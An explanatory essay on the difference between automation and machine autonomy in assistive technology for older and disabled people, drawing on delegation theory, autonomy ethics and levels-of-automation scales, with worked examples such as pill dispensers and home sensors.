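# Automation and machine autonomy in assistive AI for elderly and disabled people

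## What does it mean for a machine to act on someone's behalf?

Assistive technology is equipment that helps people do what age, illness or disability has made hard. It includes walking sticks and hearing aids, as well as a growing number of devices with sensors and software that act without anyone pressing a button. Langmann (2025), in *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home*, lists fall detectors, wheelchairs with built-in sensors, smartwatches, voice assistants, houses with sensors for light and heat, and robots for cleaning or comfort.

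A home with sensors can shut off the gas under a pan of milk before it boils over. A feeding robot is a small arm that brings food from a plate to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a spoon. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin of a person with diabetes, and some pumps adjust the dose themselves using readings from a glucose sensor. A software agent, a program that operates other programs for its user, can open the website of a benefits office and fill in the claim form. Each machine does something that the person would otherwise do herself or ask another person to do, and she lives with the result. Her blood sugar drops if the pump delivers too much insulin, and the benefits claim is made in her name.

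Some assistive machines are automated, which means they carry out a task by following steps and conditions for acting that people have fixed in advance. Others have machine autonomy. They decide, within limits, whether, when, how or for what purpose to act. Calling a machine autonomous implies nothing about its consciousness or moral standing.

### Three prototypes from Florence

Laura Burzagli's *Automation Versus Machine Autonomy* (2024) describes three systems developed by her laboratory at Italy's Institute of Applied Physics and asks what happens when such a system has to make decisions. She takes this prospect seriously partly for economic reasons. Communal residences for older people are expensive, so most of Europe tries to keep older people at home, where many need a caregiver, who also costs too much. A machine can also be present when doctors and social workers cannot.

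The kitchen system, the oldest of the three, comes from a European project. *The FOOD Project* (Burzagli, Di Fonzo and colleagues, 2014) describes it partly through invented scenarios. In one of them, Maria Rossi, who is 75 and sometimes forgetful, is warming milk when a voice from the refrigerator reminds her that her granddaughter is coming to dinner and proposes a menu. When she says fish is too expensive, the system finds another recipe, works out which ingredients are missing and orders them from the supermarket once she has authorised it. Meanwhile, the gas under the milk shuts off automatically before the pan can spill. The project built only some of these functions, and a year-long trial in 30 households had just begun when the paper appeared.

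That kitchen had no explicit AI components. Burzagli would now add them for harder tasks, such as choosing meals for people with leukaemia or planning a diet around someone's age and illnesses. The system would then be making partly medical decisions about what sick people should eat.

The prototype against loneliness began as a service for the residents of one condominium. Burzagli (2018), in *Elderly people and loneliness*, describes a tool that picks the best suggestion for a resident based on what she and the people around her are doing. In the 2024 paper's version, AI builds a profile of the user, estimates her mood from her voice and decides what type of support she should get. If company seems best, it also chooses whom to contact, based on availability and shared interests. The system therefore decides a good deal about a person: whether she is lonely, whether anyone should do something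 about it, and which neighbour to involve. The neighbour is affected too, and Burzagli asks what protection his personal data should have.

The third system helps people find their way on foot. It gathers information about routes from a pedestrian's point of view, suggests routes that suit the walker's body, senses, memory and tastes, and discusses the alternatives with her. As long as the system only offers advice, she chooses the route. But Burzagli (2019), in *People moving in a Smart City*, also wanted such systems to tell older people where they are when they are lost, and to guide them home. Before guiding a walker who has not asked for help, the system must decide that she is lost rather than taking a longer route, and that she wants to go home.

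### Sensing, planning and acting

The three prototypes share a cycle that engineers divide into sensing, planning and acting. In the sensing stage, the system collects signals and turns them into a description of the situation. In the planning stage, it selects a course of action that fits the description, the goal and any constraints people have set. In the acting stage, it carries out the plan through motors, valves, loudspeakers or messages. The action changes the situation, so the sensors take new readings and the cycle starts again.

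In a kitchen, for example, a small box inside the refrigerator registers when the door opens, along with temperature and humidity. Another box monitors the hob, further sensors detect flooding, smoke, gas and the presence of a person, and a central unit gathers the readings by radio. Burzagli and colleagues propose a service that would treat a refrigerator left unopened for two days as a possible sign that its owner is not eating properly. This takes sensing and a little interpretation, and planning comes next. They list several possible responses to abnormal behaviour in general: a sound or a message to the person, a warning to relatives or caregivers, or even a dose of medicine from a domestic robot. The acting stage then carries out whichever of these the plan contains.

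A mistake in the first step affects the steps that follow. A refrigerator door may stay shut because the owner has forgotten to eat, has hurt her hand, or has gone to stay with her daughter for the weekend. The system can message her relatives promptly and correctly and still have misinterpreted why the door stayed shut.

Until now, as Burzagli points out, a human has carried out this cycle, either the person herself or, if she is unable, her caregiver. A machine need not take over the whole cycle at once. In the scenario with Maria Rossi, the system does the sensing and planning for the supermarket order, then waits for her authorisation. When it deals with the gas that same morning, it acts without waiting. Few people would want it to order the groceries without asking but wait for permission to deal with the gas.

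### Two people and two kinds of autonomy

Engineers and ethicists use the word "autonomy" differently. Engineers call a machine more autonomous the less it depends on human control. Ethicists use the word for a person's governing of her own life, which *Personal autonomy in elderly and disabled* (Morte, Toboso and colleagues, 2020) defines as the possibility of deciding on one's life plan and executing it without illegitimate interference.

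Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, thinks there is a significant risk that giving a machine more autonomy will leave its user with less, especially if illness or disability has already reduced the user's autonomy. He cites a project to design a robot guide for blind people, in which the design team included people with visual impairments. The designers rejected a robot that would approach anyone it classified as needing help, and wanted to choose for themselves if and when to have assistance. But Wilson also holds that too little help can leave people unable to finish what they set out to do, which doesn't support their autonomy either. He offers no measurements and calls the lack of any metric for a robot's effect on its user's autonomy a major gap. The trade-off is therefore a risk to design against, but nobody has shown that it is inevitable.

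In a 1988 paper on autonomy in long-term care, Bart Collopy distinguished several meanings of the word. The two that matter most here help to show when a machine is acting on someone's behalf and when it is not. Decisional autonomy is the ability to choose, and executional autonomy is the ability to carry out what one has chosen.

A woman whose arms are paralysed can still decide that she wants her carrots before her potatoes, and wants them hot. Her decisional autonomy is intact, but she has almost no executional autonomy at meals, so she needs someone or something to carry out her choices.

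For *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023) observed 17 residents of two Dutch care units during morning care, meals and activities, and interviewed most of them at the end of the day. The residents could keep their autonomy only when staff, family and friends responded to signals of what the residents needed. Two of the 17 had aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. One of them made her wishes very clear without words and could carry out some decisions herself, while the other had handed her autonomy over to her husband, who spent most of the day with her. The study is small and concerns human helpers, but it shows how much a person's autonomy can depend on how attentive their helpers are.

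Suppose the woman with paralysed arms can choose between two feeding robots. The first works round the plate in a fixed order and offers a spoonful every twenty seconds. It has almost no machine autonomy, and she eats whatever it offers. The second uses a camera to find the food she names, works out how to pick it up, and waits until she turns her head towards the spoon. This robot makes far more decisions itself, but it also gives her far more control over what she eats and when. Greater machine autonomy can leave her freer because the robot takes over only the task of getting the food to her mouth, which she could no longer do herself.

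Morte and colleagues observe that a person who can do something only through a device is limited to what the device can do. If a feeding robot cannot handle soup, its user cannot eat soup without a human helper. It is also not always obvious what counts as mere execution. The size of a mouthful and the pace of a meal look like technical details to an engineer, but they may matter a great deal to the person eating.

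A man with dementia may still be able to cook and have firm views on what makes a good omelette, but forget that the stove is on. Carrying out his wishes exactly will not keep him safe. Some choices may have to be made for him, such as when to turn off the gas and perhaps, on a bad day, whether he should cook at all.

His trouble does not fit neatly on either side of Collopy's distinction, since he can choose a dish and perform the steps but cannot reliably hold the whole plan together. In *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* (2000), Workman, McCullough and colleagues at a Houston hospital describe two patients with a related problem, who did well on ordinary mental tests but could not form or follow a plan. One of them, a 74-year-old man who had been living in squalor, scored 28 out of 30 on a standard short examination. He joined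 in activities once someone else had started them but never began any himself. He strongly opposed a move to a nursing home but proposed no other arrangement, and the psychiatrists concluded that someone else had to decide for him. Two patients do not establish how common this is, but they suggest that some people who can state a preference need more than physical help.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A person can therefore have it for one decision and lack it for another. The man at the stove, for example, may be able to choose his lunch but unable to judge whether he can safely leave the pan.

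The machine that suits the man would be wrong for the woman. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, cites Collopy's warning that people around an older person may read "physical frailty as cognitive frailty" and then override choices she is entitled to make. A system that infers confusion from slow movements or a missed meal would make the same error every day. A machine could also make a milder version of this error with the man. Shutting off a burner he forgot takes away nothing he wanted, but permanently locking the stove would stop him from cooking.

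### Independence without self-determination

Makers and researchers often promote assistive systems as a way to preserve autonomy, and much of the time they mean independence, or getting through the day without another person's help. Langmann argues that this must be distinguished from self-determination, the freedom to make one's own informed choices, because managing without help does not guarantee that one's decisions are one's own. People who depend on help can also still make their own decisions, as the woman with paralysed arms does when she runs her own life while needing help with every mouthful.

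Another scenario from the kitchen project shows how independence can differ from self-determination. Vanda, who has heart trouble and poor eyesight, looks after her husband Giovanni, who has mild dementia. The home system helps the couple manage in their own house by reminding her of his medicines and making the shopping easier. Their children update the list of activities on her tablet every week and have written the standard messages that she sends to the shops. Vanda has certainly gained independence, but her self-determination depends on whether she can remove activities from the list, which is unclear from the scenario. The worry that families may exert too much control is realistic, since several publications that Langmann reviewed report families pressing older relatives to accept technology, often to ease their own minds.

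Cases like these raise several questions. What separates a machine that carries out a routine from one that makes a choice? Who is responsible for the consequences when a machine makes the choice? In which situations would it decide with no human there to confirm or stop it? Burzagli has no general answer and doubts that one exists yet. She asks, for instance, whether giving someone a drug should require a special authorisation that choosing a film for a lonely evening does not. The difference seems clear for most people, but she expects it to blur as a person's abilities decline and the systems take on conditions such as loneliness, which is not an illness.

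## What separates automating a task from handing over a decision?

In comparing the drug and the film, Burzagli assumes that people can tell when a machine has made a choice, and her definitions are a good way to test that assumption. She defines automation as a machine taking over a limited number of a person's actions, usually uniform, regular and cyclic ones. An automatic system does a task that a human used to do, and nobody controls it directly while it works. Her example is a system that turns on the lights by itself, although the user can turn them off. She also assumes that such a system cannot interact dangerously with anyone.

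She calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predefined goal by making independent decisions and adapting to new conditions. People set the goal, and the machine works out what it requires on a given day. She thinks assistive systems may need this ability because automated household routines, however many, are not enough to let some people live on their own.

To reach this account she takes three definitions from Müller, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial autonomous systems*, a survey of about 200 publications on factory automation. Autonomy is, respectively:

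- the ability to perform given tasks on the basis of the system's own perception, without human intervention;
- an entity's ability to structure its own actions and its environment without unwanted interference, so that it decides entirely for itself;
- the ability to make decisions and justify actions on the basis of sensor measurements, so as to adapt to changes in the system, its surroundings or its task.

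These definitions cover different machines. A lamp with a motion sensor performs a given task using its own perception, without human involvement, so a definition based on perception would make Burzagli's automatic light autonomous. Hardly any machine decides entirely for itself, because a person set its goal. A system might adapt well to a new situation without being able to justify anything it did. Burzagli's wording is closer to two other definitions in the survey, both of which mention a predefined goal.

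Müller and colleagues' survey traces the confusion to the history of the word "autonomy". It comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and originally meant the right of a person or nation to govern itself. In the second half of the twentieth century, engineers began applying it to machines, as a property that a system either has or lacks. At first they meant only that no human intervened, but critics found this too simple and added elements of artificial intelligence, such as solving problems that nobody had programmed the system to solve. The survey adopts a narrow definition, under which an autonomous system achieves its set objectives without outside intervention even when conditions are uncertain. Others kept the broad sense. Hrabia and colleagues, quoted in the survey, hold that an automation system is autonomous but usually not intelligent. Two engineers who agree on how a light works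 may therefore still differ on whether to call it automatic or autonomous.

### Why harmlessness does not belong in the definition

Suppose a pill dispenser opens one compartment at eight every morning. A doctor halves the dose of a blood pressure medicine, but nobody changes the pills in the dispenser. The next day its owner takes the old dose, stands up and faints. The dispenser is a clear case of automation because it followed a fixed schedule and made no choice, yet it injured someone. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use a simpler example, a toaster that burns a hand.

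A system can also use a lot of judgement when little is at stake. For example, it may consider a lonely user's mood and tastes when picking a film for the evening, and the worst likely result is that the user is bored.

Burzagli uses harmlessness as a working assumption, which lets her set simple devices aside and concentrate on the difficult ones. If the definition of "automatic" required harmlessness, nobody could call the dispenser automatic without first showing that it could never hurt anyone, and any injury would count as evidence that the machine had made a decision. People might then overlook whoever loaded the dispenser or failed to reload it. The danger of a task is a reason to check the machine carefully, but it doesn't show whether the machine or a person made the decision.

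A user can override both an automated task and a decision handed over to a system, so the ability to override doesn't distinguish them. She can turn off an automatic light, and she can cancel the invitation if a system has chosen a neighbour to keep her company.

### Supervision, complexity and surprise

People often use other signs to tell automation from autonomy. *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) lists the usual signs of an automatic system: some human supervision, no learning, a limited set of preset tasks, no ability to choose new goals, and little unpredictability. It then reverses the list to give a first description of autonomy. Most of the items have clear exceptions.

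Human supervision doesn't separate automating a task from handing over a decision, though many definitions of autonomy amount to the absence of a human. As bidt's *autonomous systems*, an explainer from a Bavarian research institute, points out, fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control. No one would say an airbag makes a decision. A machine can also make choices while someone watches. The feeding robot with a camera chooses the angle of the fork when it picks up a piece of carrot, even though the woman about to eat it is watching and may be able to stop the arm.

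Complexity doesn't separate the two either. Pianca and Santucci give a driverless subway as an example of automation and accept that automatic behaviour can be extremely sophisticated. People have still specified the steps, however many there are. Meanwhile, a machine that only chooses whether to ring someone's daughter can make a decision with serious consequences. According to bidt, autonomy is linked to complexity because once a task is complex enough, developers can no longer program explicitly what the system should do in every situation it may meet. So a decision is handed over when nobody has specified the answer in advance, often because the task is complex, but sometimes because the instruction is vague.

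Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, distinguishes automation from autonomy by predictability. A system is automated if we know for sure how it will behave in a given situation, and autonomous if we don't. This fits many cases, but predictability depends on who is predicting. The owner of a pill dispenser may have no idea why it beeps twice, while the engineer who designed it knows exactly. By this test, the same dispenser would be autonomous for the owner and automated for the engineer, which would be strange.

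A machine can surprise people without deciding anything. Pianca and Santucci describe simple robots that cannot learn but whose bodies, pushing against their surroundings, produce complex movements that nobody programmed. Good judgement, by contrast, can be quite predictable. A carer who has looked after a man for ten years may call the doctor on exactly the days his wife would expect, but the carer still makes a decision each time.

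The fact that a system learned its task is also weaker evidence than it seems that a decision has been handed over. Suppose engineers train a front door lock on thousands of photographs so that it opens for its owner. The owner has still fixed both the condition, that the face is hers, and the action, that the door opens. The lock may misidentify a face, but she decides who is allowed in.

Unlike the lock and the tumbling robot, the carer has discretion, which is the part of the task that someone has left for her to decide.

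### Closed and open delegation

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi of Italy's National Research Council, gives a careful account of discretion in machines, based on a theory of delegation. In this theory, a client has a goal and includes a contractor's action in her plan. The task she delegates consists of an action and its result. Delegating an action always includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a result includes delegating at least one action that produces it, possibly one the client has never heard of.

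In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, the contractor need not agree to anything. The client expects the contractor to do something useful, prefers to get the result that way, and plans not to do it herself. A man who stops memorising his pill times because he trusts the dispenser has delegated in this sense. Strict delegation requires an agreement that both sides know about and that commits the contractor to the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a work on software agents, cites the same range, from merely relying on the contractor to having it agree to take on the client's concern.

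Some researchers define delegation more narrowly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, written at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) reserve the word for tasks above the level that a system subroutine would handle, because they take delegation to include a transfer of authority and responsibility. The broader usage has an advantage for assistive technology, where people depend on very simple devices as well as sophisticated ones, because it lets us ask of both how much the client has specified.

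In closed delegation, the user specifies everything and expects the system only to carry out the instruction, as in "Open the morning compartment at eight." In open delegation, the user leaves something unspecified.

A client may ask for something without saying how to do it. "Make me some dinner" names a result, or at most a very abstract action, so the client necessarily also leaves the helper to find a plan, carry it out and sometimes choose between several plans. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, a helper has discretion when some decision about the task is delegated to it.

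Clients hand over decisions partly to save effort or because they lack the skill, but also because they don't know enough about the circumstances in advance. For example, no one can write instructions on Monday for cooking Thursday's dinner from whatever is left in the refrigerator. But a helper able to solve problems follows instructions less literally, so the client is more likely to get something she did not expect. Burzagli's kitchen would have this kind of discretion if it planned meals for someone with leukaemia.

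Alternatively, the client may leave out the condition for acting. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two instructions that look almost the same. In "if q, do x", the client has specified q. For example, she might want the gas turned off if the hob has been on for thirty minutes with nobody in the kitchen. The helper checks for this and acts, and the task remains closed. In "if it is the case, do x", the client has not said what the case is, so the helper must decide both what the condition is and when it has been met.

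People can do a lot with conditions that they spell out completely, as computer permissions show. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising software agents, includes permissions that expire at a set time and permissions that need several people's approval. A man could let an agent file his benefits claim until Friday, provided that his sister also approves. The agent would not decide whether either condition was met.

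Falcone and Castelfranchi note in a footnote that even with a fully specified condition, the helper keeps some discretion because it has to carry out the test, and a difficult test may need its own plan. For example, a motion sensor used to test for "nobody in the kitchen" can miss a man who has dozed off at the table. If any discretion made a machine autonomous, the gas valve and the smoke alarm would be autonomous too, and the word "automation" would describe almost nothing.

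This counterexample to discretion as a criterion can be answered at least in part by looking at who set the test. An engineer decided that ten minutes without movement means the kitchen is empty. The sensor applies her rule, which fails when the man falls asleep. The case is different if the system weighs sound, movement and the time of day in a way that no one specified and concludes that the kitchen is probably empty. Many designs fall between these two, which is one reason engineers have tried to divide autonomy into numbered levels.

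With that refinement, the distinction between automation and machine autonomy holds. A machine has autonomy only to the extent that neither the user nor a designer fixed the steps and conditions.

### Who checks the result?

Handing over a task does not settle who checks that it was done properly. Falcone and Castelfranchi define control as verifying that the relevant results hold, and they list four ways to assign it. The client can keep it, give it to the helper, give it to a third party, or leave it to nobody. The choice is often implicit in the arrangement, so she may not notice making it.

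Tomašev and colleagues add that checking may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events, and that some tasks have outcomes that are easier to verify than others. They treat reversibility as a separate property. Someone has time to find a mistake in a benefits claim if an agent only drafts it, but may not if the agent also sends it.

Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that a helper becomes more autonomous as the client specifies less, delegates more decisions, or gives up more of the checking. But giving up the checking doesn't always hand over a decision. A pill dispenser in the home of a man whom nobody visits works unchecked, which makes its mistakes more dangerous but gives it no decisions to make. If the machine also has to judge whether the man has swallowed the pill, and may offer another if it concludes he hasn't, then it has taken over a decision that was part of the checking.

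The division of labour can also change during a task. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), by the same two researchers, treats the freedom to reopen the negotiation as a further ingredient of autonomy. The user can narrow or widen what the helper may do, and the helper can have cooperative reasons to change its task, such as having less confidence in itself than the user has in it. A home system that is unsure about a symptom and returns the question to the user would be narrowing its own task. The theory also covers helpers that do more than anyone asked, or something different.

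### Three instructions in one house

Suppose an older woman living alone gives her home system three instructions: "Turn the heating on at 7", "Keep the room at 21 degrees" and "Call my daughter if I seem unwell".

A user who tells her heating system "Turn the heating on at 7" leaves it almost nothing to decide, because she has named both the action and the time. She or the manufacturer will have settled the remaining details in the settings, such as whether she means Sundays too and what happens when the clocks change. The radiators will come on at seven even in a July heatwave, which would be foolish but is what she asked for. She can check the result by touching the radiator.

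A user who tells a heating system to "keep the room at 21 degrees" specifies a result without saying when the boiler should run or for how long. Whether she has also handed over a decision depends on how the system works. An ordinary thermostat might switch the boiler on below 20.5 degrees and off above 21.5. She did not choose those figures, but an engineer did, so the thermostat is still following a rule that people fixed in advance.

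In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) calls autonomy a relational concept, meaning that a system is autonomous from someone or something. This thermostat's timing depends completely on the engineer and not on the woman.

A more capable controller in its place could learn how quickly her house loses heat, read the weather forecast, and operate the boiler, an electric heater and the blinds. It would choose whether to start at 5.40 or 6.15 and which of these means to use, while she would still set the target of 21 degrees. Müller and colleagues similarly describe industrial systems that can vary their intermediate goals while the overriding objective stays fixed. In her house, an intermediate goal might be to warm the hall first.

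She will usually be glad to leave the details to the controller. But if it lowers the blinds on a sunny afternoon to keep the room from overheating, and she likes to watch the street, it has made a decision that matters to her, even though it followed her instruction exactly. She can check the temperature with a thermometer, but that reading isn't enough to judge whether lowering the blinds was a good idea.

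"Call my daughter if I seem unwell" asks for the simplest of the actions but hands over the most judgement. The woman has one daughter with one telephone number, so the action is almost fully specified. But the machine must decide whether a cough, a missed breakfast and a flat voice add up to being unwell, and whether they justify waking her daughter at three in the morning. She could instead have asked for a call whenever her pulse stays above 120 for ten minutes while she is sitting down. She, or a doctor advising her, would then have decided what counts as unwell, and the machine would only have to measure her pulse.

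In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a way to list what such a request leaves unsettled. They work for a software company and have not yet tested their conceptual proposal. They call a task open to the extent that the conditions for valid action must still be resolved during the task. They sort these conditions under four questions: what exactly is the request, on what grounds may the system act, by what method, and under whose authority?

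The questions are awkward to answer for the woman's request. Does a cold count as being unwell? May the system listen to her voice in the bedroom to find out? Should it ring her daughter once or keep ringing? May it tell her daughter what it has noticed, or only ask her to get in touch?

Armesto and Kolb would have people draw a boundary in advance, which they call a delegation envelope. Inside it the system acts, at the edge it asks, and outside it the system passes the matter to a human or does nothing. They write the rule for uncertain cases as a probability. The system may take an action *a* only if

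Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) measures how serious the action is and α is the required level of confidence, which never falls as seriousness rises. A text message at noon might need little confidence and a call to the emergency services a great deal.

The envelope would narrow the machine's discretion without removing it, because the machine still estimates the probability. Someone must also choose α, and the rule guards only against the machine acting when it shouldn't. If a woman is lying on the kitchen floor, failing to call for help is the worse mistake, and a stricter threshold makes it more likely. Asking her at the edge of the envelope may not help either, if she is too ill to answer.

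This case is also the hardest to check. If the system calls the daughter for no reason, she finds out within a minute and is, in effect, the third party who checks it. But if it fails to call, no one has a result to check. Only the mother could notice the missed call, and the system is there for the times when she can't be relied on to notice.

### Can a machine decide anything?

Some philosophers would object that no decision has passed to the machine, because present machines have no real autonomy. Formosa and colleagues argue this in two stages, starting with basic agency, which they find even in bacteria. A bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. Machine learning systems, they argue, pursue only the objectives that people have programmed into them, so their apparent goals are an imitation of agency.

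Full autonomy, which adults can have, requires much more. An agent must be able to set and revise its own goals, choose among an adequate range of worthwhile options, and reflect critically on the values behind its choices. Formosa and colleagues borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but his options are too poor to let him direct his own life. Machines fall short for a different reason, which is that their values come entirely from training and they cannot question them. Formosa and colleagues compare such systems to people shaped by an oppressive upbringing.

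The objection is strong where it concerns full autonomy, and newer designs don't obviously avoid it. Pianca and Santucci describe robots that choose their own tasks while following a very general aim, such as curiosity. These robots do more than pursue a single preset objective, but humans still supplied the aim.

The claim about basic agency is more open to dispute. The bacterium did not choose survival as its goal, so a machine can't be disqualified merely because its goal came from elsewhere. Formosa and colleagues would probably answer that survival is at least the bacterium's own concern, whereas a thermostat has nothing at stake. That answer makes agency depend on having something to lose, which others don't accept as a condition. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, holds that a capacity for purposeful behaviour is enough to define agency, provided the definition is framed within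 a certain theory.

The question about assistive machines can be answered without settling this. Formosa and colleagues themselves accept what they call basic machine autonomy, a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without human input at the time. A self-driving car has it, unlike a remote-controlled one. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly leave aside any goals the helper itself might have. On their account, an agent can have discretion over how to reach a goal that is wholly someone else's, and a client can rely in the weak sense on something that has no mind.

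The thermostat with its two fixed temperatures merely carries out a decision its designers made. It is much less convincing to say that designers had already decided on the daughter's telephone call when they trained the system. They chose the training data and perhaps a threshold, but they never considered whether this woman, with this cough, was unwell enough at three in the morning for someone to ring. Neither the woman nor her daughter considered it either. The only assessment of her condition that night came from the machine, and whether the telephone rang depended on it.

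The philosophers' point still matters after the decision is made, because a machine that cannot reflect on its values cannot be blamed for a poor judgement or learn to be ashamed of it. A person can still hand discretion to such a machine, as she might leave a choice to a coin toss, though the machine, unlike the coin, responds to her condition.

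## Is the boundary a line or a scale?

Many designs fall between a thermostat that follows two fixed temperatures and a system that judges whether a woman is unwell. Engineers have tried to order them with numbered levels. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which examined how a human operator and a computer can divide the work of controlling a remote underwater vehicle. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular belief of the time that a system was either automated or not.

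To see how the scale would apply at home, suppose a woman has a prescription for an opioid painkiller. She may take half a tablet or a whole one when she needs it, up to four times a day. Her dispenser counts the tablets and uses a wristband to estimate from her movements how much pain she is in. The ten levels, in the form that later papers usually give them, would work like this:

| Level | What the machine does | The painkiller dispenser | If she does not respond |
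|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Shows nothing; she opens it by hand | No tablet |
| 2 | Offers every option | Shows the schedule and all the doses she may still take today | No tablet |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows two doses that would suit this evening | No tablet |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests half a tablet | No tablet |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Releases half a tablet when she presses "yes" | No tablet |
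| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Releases it unless she presses "stop" within a minute | Half a tablet |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Releases it and tells her | Half a tablet |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Releases it and keeps a record she can ask for | Half a tablet |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Releases it and mentions it only when it judges that she should know | Half a tablet |
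| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Releases it whatever she says | Half a tablet |

Burzagli applies the same steps to home support, but her list ends with the machine that informs the human only if asked.

### Where silence changes its meaning

At both levels 5 and 6, the dispenser proposes half a tablet and the woman can accept or refuse. If she is awake, reads the message and answers in time, she gets the same result either way. The levels differ only when she doesn't answer. The compartment then stays shut at level 5, which requires her approval, but the dispenser's proposal takes effect at level 6, which gives her only a veto.

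Decision-making authority, the right to decide what is done for a person, passes to the machine at level 6. From that level upwards, a user can receive a dose that no human chose that evening. The machine's technical ability need not change, since a medication dispenser that waits for approval can estimate her pain and open the compartment just as well. The levels above 6 mostly change what she learns afterwards and whether she can still stop the machine.

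Silence hands authority to a machine only if the machine also has discretion. A plain timer releases a pill every morning unless someone stops it, so its owner's silence also means "yes", but the timer has no discretion because she or her pharmacist set the dose and the hour beforehand. The painkiller dispenser has discretion because nobody had settled on half a tablet at nine o'clock before the dispenser proposed it.

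The machine can also influence her below level 6. When it narrows the options at level 3, she may never see the one she would have preferred, such as waiting another hour. If she presses "yes" every time without being able to check the suggestion, her approval may not give her much control. Even so, the machine dispenses no drug at these levels until she acts.

She might also say that she agreed to the veto when she set up the dispenser, so her silence is a "yes" given in advance. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with this argument. Haklidir cites earlier robotics research that accepts silent acquiescence as consent in morally neutral situations. Taking an opioid is not such a situation, though letting a robot pass in a corridor might be. He also treats consent as weakening over time, because circumstances change and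 a person may want to withdraw it.

Haklidir proposes a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that an earlier consent no longer covers what a robot is about to do:

Γ = α·IR + β·t + γ·D + λ·A

IR is how irreversible the action is. The second term, t, is the time since the person consented, as a share of the longest time consent can remain valid. D is the number of times one machine has passed the task to another, as a share of the permitted maximum, and A is how vague the original consent was. The four weights add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system must ask for consent again or bring in a human.

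In Haklidir's worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later the last in a chain of three robots is about to give him a tablet. Haklidir scores the action on four factors, giving irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the time since consent, the chain of robots and the vagueness of the agreement 0.2 each. Consent counts for eight hours at most. The tablet gets 0.24 for irreversibility, 0.075 for time, 0.12 for the chain and 0.06 for vagueness. The total of 0.495 is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. With the other figures unchanged, the patient's agreement would stop covering the tablet after 72 minutes. Haklidir chose the numbers as an illustration and says that real ones would need empirical work. The example still shows the problem with relying on a single agreement at installation, because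 a dispenser that never asks again treats the woman's first "yes" as permanent.

### A minute to say no

A veto works well for an operator who sits at a console watching for messages, but many people who need a pill dispenser spend much of the day asleep or not watching for messages.

Suppose the wristband registers restless movement at three in the morning and the dispenser offers half a tablet. The woman is asleep, so the minute passes and the tablet drops. Opioids cause drowsiness, so each dose makes her less likely to object to the next. She is therefore least able to veto a dose when she is unusually drowsy, which is itself a reason not to take more.

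Someone who is awake may still be too slow. Some people with severe paralysis control a screen with a single switch. The screen highlights each item in turn, and they press the switch when it reaches the one they want. If there are twelve items and each stays lit for three seconds, a user may wait 36 seconds for "stop". If she misses it, she has to wait another 36 seconds, and by then the minute is over. She also has to notice and read the message before she can start.

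Speech can fail as well. One of the nursing home residents in van Loon's study had lost much of her language but made her wishes very clear without words. If she shook her head, a nurse would understand, but a dispenser that responds only to the word "stop" would still release the tablet.

In all these cases the tablet drops into a tray, and the woman can still refuse it by leaving it there. An infusion pump at the same level would have put the drug into her body, and Haklidir points out that nobody can recover medication after a robot has given it. At level 6, the pump therefore has more power over her than the dispenser does. The tray isn't a complete safeguard, since she may wake to find two half tablets in it and assume she should take both.

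A longer window would help the woman with the switch but not the one who is asleep. A system could also treat silence as neither "yes" nor "no". *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks* describes a robot that watches a person work and, if she has not reached the next step within a set time, assumes she is having difficulty. A dispenser that gets no answer could similarly keep the compartment shut and ring a neighbour. It would sometimes ring unnecessarily, because people also fail to answer when they are thinking or watching television.

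Silence shouldn't always mean "no", though. A system that needs a man's approval to turn off the gas would leave it on while he slept. Whoever chooses the default has to weigh acting when the person would have refused against failing to act when they would have agreed, and the balance is different for gas and for opioids.

### Why one number is not enough

The ten-level scale ranks machines by how far they can go without a human's agreement, not by how much they work out for themselves. A plain timer that releases pills automatically and keeps a record for anyone who asks is at level 8, although it has no discretion. A system that estimates a woman's pain from her voice, sleep and movements and recommends a dose is only at level 4.

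In 2000 Sheridan revised the scheme with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens so that a system could have a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under the revised scheme, the timer rates high only for carrying out the action, since people have already chosen it. The system that recommends a dose rates high for gathering and analysing information, lower for choosing, and very low for acting if it only displays its advice.

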